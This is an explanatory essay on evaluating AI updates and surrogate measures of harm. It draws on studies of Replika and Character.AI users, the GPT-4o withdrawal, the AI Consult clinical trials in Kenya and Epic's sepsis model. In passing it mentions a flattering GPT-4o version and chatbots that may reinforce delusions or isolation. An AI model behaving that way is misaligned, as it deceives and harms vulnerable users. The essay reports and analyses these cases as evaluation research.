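Access to GPT-4o ended at different times for different customers, which offers another possible comparison. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business, enterprise and education customers could use it in custom chatbots for another seven weeks. This extension depended on account type, so attachment to the model had less influence on who kept access. But an employee who uses a custom chatbot to draft contracts is a poor comparison for someone who has lost a companion, and there is little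 reason to expect distress in the two groups to follow the same trend.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, applied difference-in-differences to Reddit posts. They compared 1,984 users of Replika, a companion chatbot, with three groups: 5,849 people who posted in forums about ChatGPT and similar chatbots, 5,657 who posted about voice assistants and 6,770 who posted about neither. They matched people on posting habits, vocabulary and earlier signs of distress, then used software to classify posts from the year before and the year after each person's start date. The share of posts expressing suicidal thoughts rose by about 0.6 to 1.4 percentage points more among the Replika users, depending on the comparison group. The share expressing loneliness rose by 0.4 to 0.6 points more.

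The start date is a weak point because it is the day someone first posted in a Replika forum, and they may have been using the app for months by then. Some people may even have joined a forum because an update had upset them, since the study covers 2023, when Replika removed erotic role-play. Their recorded start date would then reflect the loss of a feature rather than their first use of the app.

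People also tend to look for a companion when life is going badly. Many of the 18 users whom Yuan and colleagues interviewed had started using Replika when they were lonely or lacked other support. If someone's marriage ended in March and they joined a Replika forum in April, their posts would probably have become sadder even without Replika. Yuan and colleagues checked for parallel trends but acknowledge that such events could still affect the result. The study is decent evidence that people wrote more troubled posts after joining these forums, but weaker evidence that Replika was the reason. It doesn't compare versions of Replika, so it can't show whether an update helped.

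### Ratings by version

App store reviews usually include a version number, which seems to solve the problem of who used what. Munira and Manikonda (2026), in *The Day My Chatbot Changed*, collected 210,840 Google Play reviews of Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, from May 2023 to September 2025. They linked each review to an app version and focused on the 53,927 that gave one or two stars. They called a version a "shock" version if its average rating differed from its predecessor's by more than 0.3 stars.

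Ratings rose and fell from version to version, and the falls were often larger than the rises. Angry and sad language was only slightly more common in the negative reviews of shock versions. Reviewers mostly complained about filters, login trouble, adverts, technical faults and worse conversations, although some mentioned addiction or mental illness.

The 0.3 threshold is roughly the average change between versions, so changes that large aren't rare. They can also occur by chance. If two versions each had 25 reviews and individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 stars, the difference between their averages would exceed 0.3 about half the time even if users liked both versions equally.

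An app version isn't the same as a model version, because the chatbot runs on the company's servers and the company can change the model without anyone installing anything. Keen users may also install a new version sooner, so the people using each version may differ. The data include only people who chose to write a review. Munira and Manikonda don't follow individuals, so a fall in ratings could mean that the same people became unhappier or that different people wrote in. Their results could help a company find an unpopular release, but they would be a poor way to find a harmful one, since the flattering GPT-4o might well have earned good reviews.

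### People who don't come back

Following the same people solves some of these problems if they stay in the study. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI and tried to survey them again about a year later, but 62.9 percent dropped out, leaving 439. Average agreement with "I am satisfied with my life", on a scale from 1 to 7, was 4.99 in the first survey and 4.41 in the second.

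That looks like a fall of 0.58, but the first average covers all 1,182 people and the second covers only the 439 who came back. The whole fall could have occurred without anyone's satisfaction changing, if those who returned had started at 4.41 and the other 743 at 5.33:

$$\frac{439 \times 4.41 + 743 \times 5.33}{1{,}182} \approx 4.99$$

Dropout probably explains at least part of the fall. Most of those who dropped out had stopped using Prolific, the website through which the researchers recruited them, but Zhang and colleagues found that heavier users and people with higher well-being in the first survey were less likely to return.

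Zhang and colleagues took account of each person's earlier answers and adjusted statistically for dropout, rather than treating the raw fall as their finding. They found that people who stayed more involved with chatbots tended to have lower well-being and to spend less time with other people. The adjustment can't fully correct for differences that nobody measured. The researchers also didn't know what Character.AI had changed between the surveys, so they couldn't separate any effects of updates from everything else that happened that year.

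In a vendor's own survey, dropout could easily make an update look better than it is. Suppose 200 of 1,000 users have a distress score of 8 and the other 800 have a score of 3, for an average of 4.0. The company releases an update that makes nobody feel better, but half of the users who scored 8 dislike it and leave. The average among the remaining 900 falls to about 3.6. The company could truthfully report that its users were less distressed after the update, even though the 100 who left might be doing worse than before.

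### Distress caused by the update itself

An update can also hurt people by taking away something they relied on. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, some users protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o. Lai analysed 1,482 English posts from 6 to 14 August. About 27 percent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion or friend, and about 13 percent described depending on it for work or other tasks. One user wrote, "I am in full grief mode today." Another credited GPT-4o with saving them from anxiety and depression.

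The posts came from only 381 accounts, an average of almost four each, and Lai cautions that people may exaggerate grief for a public audience. Some of the anger was about how OpenAI made the change. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice invoked users' rights more often than other posts (27.7 versus 14.9 percent), but weren't clearly more likely to express grief or betrayal. Anger at a company isn't a mental health crisis, but a count of protest posts would combine the two.

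Wu collected a much larger set of 61,846 posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts, dating from August 2025 to March 2026, and used a language model to sort them by subject. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 percent mentioned trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship. People who were glad to see GPT-4o go had little reason to use the hashtag, so neither Wu nor Lai can estimate what share of its users suffered when it was withdrawn, or how many needed help.

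*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) gives a somewhat broader picture because it covers a general forum, Reddit's main one for ChatGPT. It classified 27 percent of posts from the week after GPT-5 came out (1,332 posts) as complaints about the new version, the loss of GPT-4o or missing conversations. About 30 percent of those complaints involved therapy, companionship or some other emotional use. Emotional loss was therefore a substantial part of the backlash, though apparently not most of it.

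In *Large Language Lovers*, Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) analysed 41,867 posts and comments from a Reddit forum for people with AI partners, surveyed 43 people and interviewed 13. Participants found model changes and new safeguards more disruptive than the opinions of friends or the public. Lee and colleagues also tested for shifts in mood and subject around GPT-5's release. But they drew mainly on the forum's most popular and most recent posts, so posts from before and after the release may differ partly because of how they were sampled. The survey and interviews reached people willing to discuss their relationships, and people who had lost a companion and left the forum were probably harder to find.

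Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Disrupted Companionship*, looked for the same effect across products. They compiled 30 events on 19 platforms in which a company changed or ended people's relationships with an AI companion. They analysed Reddit posts as an interrupted time series, with comparison series to account for wider trends. Expressions of anxiety, stress, suicidal thoughts and grief rose immediately after these events. Several of these increases were larger when the change cut off the relationship more completely.

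This is the best evidence here that updates can cause distress, but it can't show how often they do. Do and colleagues included an event only if users had reacted badly or a companion had disappeared completely. That suits a study of disruptive changes, but it leaves out updates that people accepted quietly. The posts also come from a forum rather than a fixed group of patients, so the share of distressed posts depends on who chooses to post. If 50 upset members start posting every day while contented members stay silent, that share will rise even if few people feel worse than the week before.

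A change meant to improve safety can also distress users. After a 14-year-old user's suicide and the legal pressure that followed, Character.AI announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chat. Research cited by Do and colleagues found that the loss of access was highly distressing for some users. The ban may still have been the right decision if it prevented more harm than it caused.

People can feel that they have lost an AI companion even when they can still talk to it. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, studied what happened when Replika stopped taking part in erotic role-play and began replying to sexual messages with "let's change the subject". The change left some users feeling that they were dealing with someone else, and the researchers linked this to mourning and worse mental health.

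A count of undesired responses would miss this kind of harm. "Let's change the subject" could be the answer a company's rules require. Even if GPT-5 answered every message well, it might not be the companion someone had talked to every night for a year. If that person closes the app and stops eating, a grader would find no bad answer. A count of ChatGPT's answers would also leave out anyone who kept talking to GPT-4o through the developer interface, where OpenAI left it available.

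Users' distress after a model is withdrawn doesn't prove that the model was good for them. Smokers who quit are often miserable for a while, even though quitting improves their health. Some GPT-4o users may have lost a source of comfort, while others may have lost something that was keeping them isolated or encouraging a delusion. Researchers would find it hard to tell these groups apart with a survey in the first week.

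Suppose an update prevents 20 mental health crises over a year because the new model handles delusions better, but 50,000 people were attached to the old one. If losing it causes a crisis for 1 in 5,000 of them, that adds 10 crises, and the update still prevents 10 overall. If it causes a crisis for 1 in 1,000, that adds 50, and the update does more harm than good. The company's rate of undesired responses could fall by the same amount in both cases.

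The length of the study could also change the answer. In the first case, if all 10 crises come in the first month and the benefit builds up evenly, the update will have prevented fewer than two crises by then. A one-month study would show that the update did harm, even though a one-year study would show that it helped.

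## AI Consult in Kenyan clinics: fewer clinician errors, no measured gain for patients

Researchers studying AI Consult, a tool that uses an OpenAI model to check clinicians' notes, have measured both mistakes and patients' health. The tool raises the same question of whether fewer recorded mistakes lead to fewer people being harmed, even though it isn't a chatbot and patients never see it.

Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, built AI Consult into its medical records software. Its patients mostly see clinical officers rather than doctors. Clinical officers have three years of training and a year's internship. When the officer fills in an important field, such as the diagnosis or prescription, the software sends the notes so far to GPT-4o, without the patient's name. The model returns advice and a colour, but the officer makes every decision. Green means no concerns,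 yellow means there is advice the officer can choose to read, and red opens a pop-up the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes the tool at its best. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. A yellow alert flagged his fast heart rate, so Njeri listened to his chest, heard a whoosh and sent him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

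### Fewer errors in the notes

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool between 30 January and 18 April 2025. The team came from Penda and OpenAI, and OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis. Penda chose at random which half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics would get AI Consult. Choosing within each clinic was sensible because the clinics serve different kinds of patients. After some clinicians had left, 57 had the tool and 49 didn't. (The two groups in the paper's own table add up to only 39,579 visits. The larger total looks like a slip, because OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) gives 20,859 visits for one group where the paper has 20,589.)

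A panel of 108 physicians checked the notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits for clinically meaningful errors, without knowing which clinicians had AI Consult. In the main study period, which followed a month of settling in, clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors (95 percent confidence interval 7 to 24) and 13 percent fewer treatment errors (7 to 18) than clinicians without it.

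The reported reductions imply that the panel found treatment errors in about 57 percent of visits without the tool and 49 percent with it. Many of these errors were probably omissions that made little difference to the patient. It's hard to believe that half of Penda's patients got dangerous care, and the panel's standard for good treatment included patient education and follow-up instructions as well as the right drugs.

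The panel could also judge only what clinicians had written down. By the end of the study, a typical note was about 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it. An officer who checks a child for dehydration but doesn't record it will look careless, and a tool that prompts the officer to record it will make the same care look better. Fuller notes can't easily explain the whole difference in errors, because the panel also found fewer wrong prescriptions in the AI Consult group, and documenting a wrong prescription more thoroughly doesn't correct it.

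When Korom and colleagues had two OpenAI models grade the notes in place of the physicians, the apparent benefit grew. Treatment errors fell by 21.5 percent in GPT-4.1's grading and 19.1 percent in o3's, compared with 12.7 percent in the physicians'. Korom and colleagues suggest that this may be an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people work towards it. Clinicians had revised their notes until one OpenAI model no longer flagged problems, and then another OpenAI model graded the result. The tests of chatbots by OpenAI and others also rely on AI judges, so they could overstate an improvement in the same way.

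Penda phones patients eight days after a visit to ask how they are. Among those who answered, 3.8 percent of the AI Consult group weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent of the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). About 60 percent of patients have no answer on record, so Korom and colleagues treat this result as exploratory. The groups were also about equally likely to go to another clinic or make an unplanned return visit. OpenAI reported the patient results in its announcement, much further down than the fall in errors, and said that a randomised trial was under way to study patient outcomes further.

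The share of patients who seek care elsewhere can also be a misleading measure of quality. Of the patients who got inappropriate medicines, 7.9 percent looked for care outside Penda, compared with 12.3 percent of those who got only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues think patients may judge a visit partly by whether they got the medicine they felt they needed. A patient who wants antibiotics for a cold will probably be satisfied if they get them and may try a pharmacy if they don't. If so, a tool that prevented needless prescriptions could lead more patients to seek care elsewhere even though it had improved their care.

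### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, June 2026), reports a stricter test of almost the same tool. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for the tool but had no part in designing or analysing the trial.

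The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, an unplanned hospital visit, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or a death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, which left far fewer gaps in the data than in the first study. Kenyan family physicians then decided which events counted as failures, without knowing which patients' clinicians had the tool.

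| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Admitted to hospital or died | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

The notes did improve again. The physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and with the tool the odds of a better rating were about 70 percent higher for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes.

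The table shows slightly more treatment failure with AI Consult. But after adjusting for clinic and clinician, Agweyu and colleagues' main estimate was that the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool. The groups needed some adjustment because they came from different mixes of clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23 percent of the patients in the AI Consult group but only 9 percent of the others.

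An uneven mix of clinics can hide a real improvement, just as a change in the mix of a chatbot's users can. The adjusted estimate is therefore better, though unlike the raw count, it depends on a statistical model. The news coverage could easily have confused readers, because Michigan Public reported a 23 percent decrease in treatment failures that wasn't statistically significant, while the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gave the raw figures of 2.2 and 2.0 percent.

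The 95 percent confidence interval for the adjusted odds ratio runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the trial couldn't rule out a 45 percent reduction in the odds of treatment failure or an 8 percent increase. Agweyu and colleagues estimate 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more. If that held for all of Penda's roughly 400,000 visits a year, AI Consult would prevent about 2,000 failures a year, with a range from 5,200 fewer failures to 400 more.

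Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest, but their interval doesn't rule out that the tool prevented nearly half of all treatment failures. At a running cost of 4 US cents per patient, an effect that large would make it one of the most cost-effective interventions in medicine. They also write in the abstract that the tool "did not reduce treatment failure", but the trial didn't show whether it did.

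Agweyu and colleagues call the tool safe, though they caution that the trial was too small to detect rare harms and that finding no difference doesn't prove equal safety. The independent reviewers didn't blame the tool for any hospital admission or death, but the interval for admissions and deaths combined runs from 70 percent lower odds to 94 percent higher.

### Why better notes didn't lead to a clear gain

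The trial recorded only 196 treatment failures. Agweyu and colleagues had planned it to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2 to 1 percent, but the first study suggests that so large an effect was unlikely. If every treatment failure resulted from a treatment error, and the errors AI Consult prevented were as dangerous as the ones it missed, 13 percent fewer errors would mean 13 percent fewer failures, or about 17 per 1,000 patients instead of 20. Even under these generous assumptions, the trial was much too small to detect the benefit.

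The trial's ratings may point to a bigger improvement in care. If half of the treatment plans were poor without the tool, a 71 percent increase in the odds of a good plan would reduce the poor ones by about a quarter, still well short of halving them. Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the trial, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

The small number of failures is enough to explain the result, so it doesn't show that reducing errors has no benefit for patients. But other explanations are also plausible, and some of them would limit the benefit however many patients took part.

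One possible reason the trial measured no gain for patients is that most people who visit a primary care clinic get better anyway. About 60 percent of the trial's patients had fevers or infections. Alastair Denniston, a co-author, said in the University of Birmingham's announcement that when illnesses clear up by themselves, even much better clinical reasoning may change outcomes only slightly. The trial also left out people who needed emergency treatment or immediate referral, the patients a mistake is probably most likely to harm within two weeks.

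A longer follow-up might reveal benefits for illnesses that do damage slowly. If Njeri had missed the murmur, the baby with the heart defect might still have seemed fine two weeks later, and the trial would have recorded a successful visit. Untreated high blood pressure can take years to cause a stroke. But clinicians with AI Consult newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7 percent of the adults concerned, compared with 5.5 percent without it, a difference well within the range of chance. There is therefore no sign that a longer follow-up would have shown a benefit for high blood pressure.

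Clinicians also ignored much of the advice. The physicians on the trial's panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92 percent of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5 percent of these cases, partly in 57.3 percent and not at all in 23.2 percent. The panel thought that about seven in ten of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified.

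Penda had met the same problem in the first study. At the start, clinicians left a red alert unresolved in 35 to 40 percent of visits, whether or not they could see the alerts. Managers then coached the clinicians who had the tool and showed them how they ranked against their colleagues, and their rate fell to 20 percent. The trial added no such incentives, so it tested the tool as busy clinicians use it, which is what a clinic needs to know when deciding whether to buy it. The trial is less useful for judging the advice itself, because patients can't benefit from good warnings that clinicians don't act on.

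The two groups' exposure to the tool may also have differed less than the trial design suggests. The trial began four days after the first study ended, in the same network and with about as many clinicians, so many of them probably took part in both. If Penda redid the group assignments, around half of the clinicians without the tool had just spent eleven weeks using it. They had probably learned from it, since the share of its users' visits that began with a red alert fell from 45 to 35 percent during the first study. Clinicians also work side by side and share advice, and a software fault briefly gave some of the control group access to the tool.

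Patients may have shown no measured gain because the errors AI Consult prevents seldom matter, which would be a problem for anyone who relies on error counts. Physicians rated diagnoses and plans more highly with the tool, but several more concrete measures didn't improve. Among patients with a temperature of at least 38°C, 76 percent got antibiotics with the tool and 79 percent without it, and there was no clear difference in whether clinicians used antibiotics correctly. But the tool reserves its red alerts for the most dangerous mistakes, and preventing one of those could do more good than correcting a hundred incomplete notes. A larger trial could show how much patients gain overall, but to learn which corrections produced the gain, researchers would need to compare the outcomes of patients whose clinicians made different kinds of error.

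Both studies compare care with AI Consult to care without it. Neither compares two versions of the tool, so they are not evidence about an update. According to OpenAI, the first study used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Agweyu and colleagues describe their model as a May 2025 release, but their trial started in April 2025. Either the model changed during the trial or the date is wrong, perhaps a typo for May 2024, when GPT-4o was first released.

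To test an update, Penda would have to give half of its clinicians the old model and half the new one. The difference between the two groups would probably be smaller than the difference between having the tool and not having it, and so even harder to detect. Penda's software also has a "shadow mode" that records alerts without showing them. This would make it easy to compare the alerts that two versions raise on the same notes, but it wouldn't show how clinicians would respond to them.

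### When a surrogate can stand in for an outcome

The clinicians' error rate is a surrogate endpoint for patients' health, as a chatbot's rate of undesired responses would be. Medical researchers often use surrogates. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that 17 to 78 percent of trials have one as their main outcome, depending on the field and on how surrogates are defined.

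A surrogate must do more than correlate with the outcome. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed that a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate should also be a valid test of whether it affects the outcome. This requires the surrogate to capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. Researchers often restate Prentice's criteria as four conditions, as in *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint*, a study of multiple sclerosis. The table applies them to AI Consult, with clinicians' errors as the surrogate.

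| Condition | Evidence for AI Consult |
|---|---|
| The treatment changes the health outcome | Unclear: the interval includes no effect |
| The treatment changes the surrogate | Yes: better ratings in both studies |
| The surrogate and the outcome go together | Plausible, but neither study established it for treatment failure |
| After accounting for the surrogate, the treatment has no further effect on the outcome | Can't be judged without a clear effect on the outcome |

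The fourth condition is the hardest to meet. Suppose that 3 percent of patients get worse after a visit with an error and 1 percent after a visit without one, whether or not the clinician has the tool. If the tool cuts the share of visits with an error from 50 to 40 percent, the share of patients who get worse falls from 2.0 to 1.8 percent. All of that benefit comes from preventing errors, so errors are a good surrogate here.

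Now suppose that clinicians also begin to trust the green tick and stop asking patients to come back if they feel worse. The raters don't notice this, so it doesn't add to the error count, but the risk of getting worse after an apparently error-free visit rises from 1 to 1.5 percent. Overall, 2.1 percent of patients now get worse, more than before the clinic had the tool, even though errors have fallen by a fifth.

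Whether a surrogate works also depends on the treatments being compared. Prentice's example is blood pressure, which might stand in for heart disease in a trial of two blood pressure drugs but probably not in a trial of drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, a count of undesired responses might be a fair surrogate when judging an update that changes how a chatbot answers suicidal users, but it would be a poor one if the update also takes away a companion people were attached to, because the count doesn't include their grief.

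Researchers can seldom establish the fourth condition from a single trial. A small trial will often show no significant treatment effect after adjusting for the surrogate, even if the surrogate misses half of the effect. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints*, a guide to statistical software, cites this lack of power as one reason researchers began using data from several trials.

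### Drugs that fixed the heartbeat and killed the patient

The best-known failure of a surrogate emerged within months of Prentice's paper. Doctors knew that heart attack survivors were more likely to die suddenly if their hearts often produced extra, early beats. Several drugs could suppress those beats. Nobody had shown that the drugs also prevented deaths, though it seemed reasonable to expect that they would.

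The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), the researchers first tried the drugs on 2,309 patients, and in 1,727 of them, or 75 percent, a drug suppressed the extra beats. Only these patients, for whom a drug had already succeeded by the surrogate measure, went on to the main part of the trial, in which the researchers randomly gave them either the drug or a placebo.

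Over an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide died (7.7 percent), as did 22 of the 725 taking a placebo (3.0 percent). The drugs multiplied the risk of death by about 2.5 (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), and the researchers stopped giving both. In the final analysis, summarised by NEJM Journal Watch (1991), 63 of 755 patients on the drugs and 26 of 743 on placebo had died, or about one extra death for every 21 people treated. Arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, caused much of the excess.

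The trial had about a sixth as many patients as the one in Kenya, but it gave a clear answer because deaths were fairly common and the drugs had a large effect. Without a placebo group, doctors might not have noticed the harm, because when eight in 100 heart attack survivors die within a year, their doctors will naturally blame the heart attacks.

There's no reason to think that safety updates to chatbots are anywhere near as dangerous as these drugs. But high-risk chatbot users are like the heart patients in that some of them will come to harm whatever the company does. If a new version made things worse for them, each case would look like an illness taking its course, and the company's falling count of undesired responses would seem reassuring.

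### Testing a chatbot's safety score

A surrogate is more trustworthy if larger effects on it go with larger effects on the outcome across many trials. Each trial provides one estimate of the treatment's effect on the surrogate and one of its effect on health. AI Consult has only one such pair of estimates so far, and the health estimate is very uncertain. Even with a precise health estimate, a single pair could not show how the two effects are related.

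For a chatbot, the equivalent of a trial is an update that reaches some users before others, with chance deciding who gets it first. The researchers would compare both the safety score and a health outcome, such as emergency visits for self-harm, between people with the new version and people still on the old one. After several updates, they could fit a line:

$$\text{change in harm} = a + b \times \text{change in score} + \text{error}$$

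Here $b$ is how much the harm changes per point of change in the score. Ideally $a$ is close to zero, so that people's health stays the same when an update doesn't change the score. The error term should be small, since it is the part of the health effect that the score doesn't predict.

The table shows five invented updates and two possible sets of results. Both sets contain the same five health effects in a different order.

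| Update | Fall in undesired responses | Fall in self-harm visits: score predicts benefit | Fall in self-harm visits: score doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 2% | 9% |
| B | 20% | 5% | 19% |
| C | 40% | 9% | 2% |
| D | 60% | 16% | 5% |
| E | 80% | 19% | 16% |

In both sets, every update improved the score and reduced self-harm visits, by about 10 percent on average. A company could truthfully announce that all five of its updates had made people safer. But the size of the score improvement helps predict the reduction in visits only in the first set. There, a sixth update that halved undesired responses would probably reduce self-harm visits by about 12 percent. In the second set, the best guess for a sixth update would be about 10 percent, whatever its score.

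Two or three updates wouldn't be enough. Unrelated numbers would fall about as close to a straight line as those in the first set (a correlation of 0.99 or more, in either direction) roughly once in 11 times with three updates, but almost never with five. These calculations treat each health effect as exact. In practice, each would have a wide margin of error unless the study was much larger than the Kenyan trial, and the resulting scatter could hide a real relationship.

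The updates would also need to cut undesired responses by different amounts. If each one cut them by about 50 percent, nobody could tell whether bigger cuts do more good. Failed updates would be especially useful. The flattering version of GPT-4o from April 2025 could have shown whether health gets worse when a model's behaviour does, if it had lasted long enough and someone had measured both.

The company would have to keep the score's definition and graders fixed, or rescore old versions whenever it changed them. It would also have to keep checking whether the score predicts health effects once developers started training models to do well on it, because optimizing for a measure can make it less reliable (Goodhart's law). The fairest check would be to predict an update's health effect from its score before anyone knows the result.

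Companies could start collecting health data now, even though the data from any single update would not give a clear answer. Manyara and colleagues recommend that trials using a surrogate as their main outcome consider recording the real outcome too, even if they are too small to detect an effect on it, because other researchers need such data to validate the surrogate and spot harm. This step is easy to leave out. Before OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Clinicians in April 2026, physicians reviewed 6,924 conversations and rated 99.6 percent of the answers safe and accurate. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches Clinician AI as Kenya Studies Show Mixed Results* (2026) points out that the review did not assess what happened to patients.

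## Epic's revised sepsis model: when the definition changes with the software

Researchers have compared the old and new versions of another clinical tool, the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals use.

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early antibiotics improve the odds of survival, but the first signs are easy to mistake for other conditions. Many hospitals keep their patient records in software from Epic Systems. Epic's sepsis model uses those records, including test results, vital signs and earlier diagnoses, to score each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 to 20 minutes. Staff get an alert when the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen.

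### The first version at Michigan

Epic's documents listed an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Random guessing would have an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1.

In June 2021, University of Michigan researchers published what they described as the first independent validation of Epic's sepsis model. They used 38,455 stays at the university's hospitals in 2018 and 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* (2021), the AUC was only 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 18 percent of all stays but missed 67 percent of those with sepsis. Only 12 percent of the flagged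 stays involved sepsis. Healthcare Innovation reported that 60 percent of the patients the model missed got timely antibiotics anyway.

Epic replied that the researchers hadn't tuned the model first and had chosen a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to flag as many possible cases as it can. It also pointed out that the model would probably have caught 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). Catching them would be valuable, but staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients for each one. The choice of threshold also can't explain the AUC, which covers every possible threshold. When a later study found the alerts less timely than those from older scoring methods, Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that the study's threshold was higher than most of its customers use.

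Much of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis and when it starts. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic had used a different definition and wasn't wrong in its analysis (University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). Epic had counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. On that definition, a patient whose sepsis nobody noticed or billed for doesn't count as a miss. The Michigan team used criteria based on those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

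The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so it could raise a patient's score because a doctor already suspected an infection. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues measured how much this mattered in 77,582 Michigan hospital stays (*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, 2024). They kept the model, the patients and the definition of sepsis the same, and changed only which scores they counted.

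| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before clinicians also began tests or treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Some of the drop may occur because the model has less information early in a stay. But an alert is most useful before anyone suspects sepsis, and the first version did no better than chance at that point.

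### What Epic changed

Epic began work on a second version of its sepsis model in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study came out, and released it in 2022. Company documents STAT obtained showed that Epic now recommended training the model on each hospital's own data before use. Epic had also made the model rely less on antibiotic orders and changed the definition of sepsis onset (STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*).

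The new definition, Sepsis-3, requires a suspected infection and a clear worsening of organ function at around the same time. Researchers usually assume that clinicians suspected an infection if they ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, 2022) that Sepsis-3 didn't exist when the company developed its first model. The definition appeared in 2016, after the period covered by the first model's data but two years before Epic released that model.

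*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that Epic's own tests gave the second version an AUC of 0.84 to 0.88. The first version's range was 0.76 to 0.83, but the two models were predicting different events, so the real improvement could be smaller or larger than the gap between the ranges.

Dutta and colleagues ran the second version on 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals in 2024 and checked the same scores against three definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 0.85 with the CDC's surveillance definition, 0.89 with Sepsis-3 and 0.94 with a definition based on Medicare's quality measure. That spread of 0.09 is bigger than the gap of about 0.065 between the midpoints of Epic's old and new ranges. A vendor could therefore report a better or worse AUC by changing only the definition of sepsis.

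Michigan's own figures are just as easy to misread. In 2021, the first version flagged 33 percent of sepsis cases there and wrongly flagged 17 percent of other patients. In a study published in 2026, the second version flagged 60 percent of cases and again wrongly flagged 17 percent of other patients, so detection seems to have nearly doubled. But the share of flagged patients who had sepsis rose only from 12 to 13 percent, so the alerts seem as unreliable as before.

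Neither comparison is sound, because the definition had changed. Sepsis was also rarer in the second study, at 4 percent of patients instead of 7, which alone would make more of the alerts false. If 7 percent of patients had had sepsis, the second version's alerts would have been right about 21 percent of the time:

$$\frac{0.60 \times 0.07}{0.60 \times 0.07 + 0.17 \times 0.93} \approx 0.21$$

### Both versions on the same patients

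To avoid this problem, evaluators can run both versions on the same patients and judge them by one definition. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) did this for 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, including Michigan's, using the Sepsis-3 definition throughout.

| Range across the four systems | Version 1 | Version 2 |
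|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis, at a threshold that catches 60% of cases | 7 to 14% | 13 to 26% |

The second version did better at every site and every threshold. Epic had told the researchers to expect an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86, and this time the outside results roughly matched the vendor's figures. The favourable result is more convincing because Wong also led the critical 2021 study. When the second version caught a case, its warning typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, depending on the site.

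The comparison favours the new version in some ways. Epic built it to predict Sepsis-3, the definition Wong and colleagues used to judge both versions. Each hospital had also trained it on local records, which nobody had done for the old one. A hospital deciding whether to switch may not care where the improvement comes from, but these results can't show how much better the new software would be without local training.

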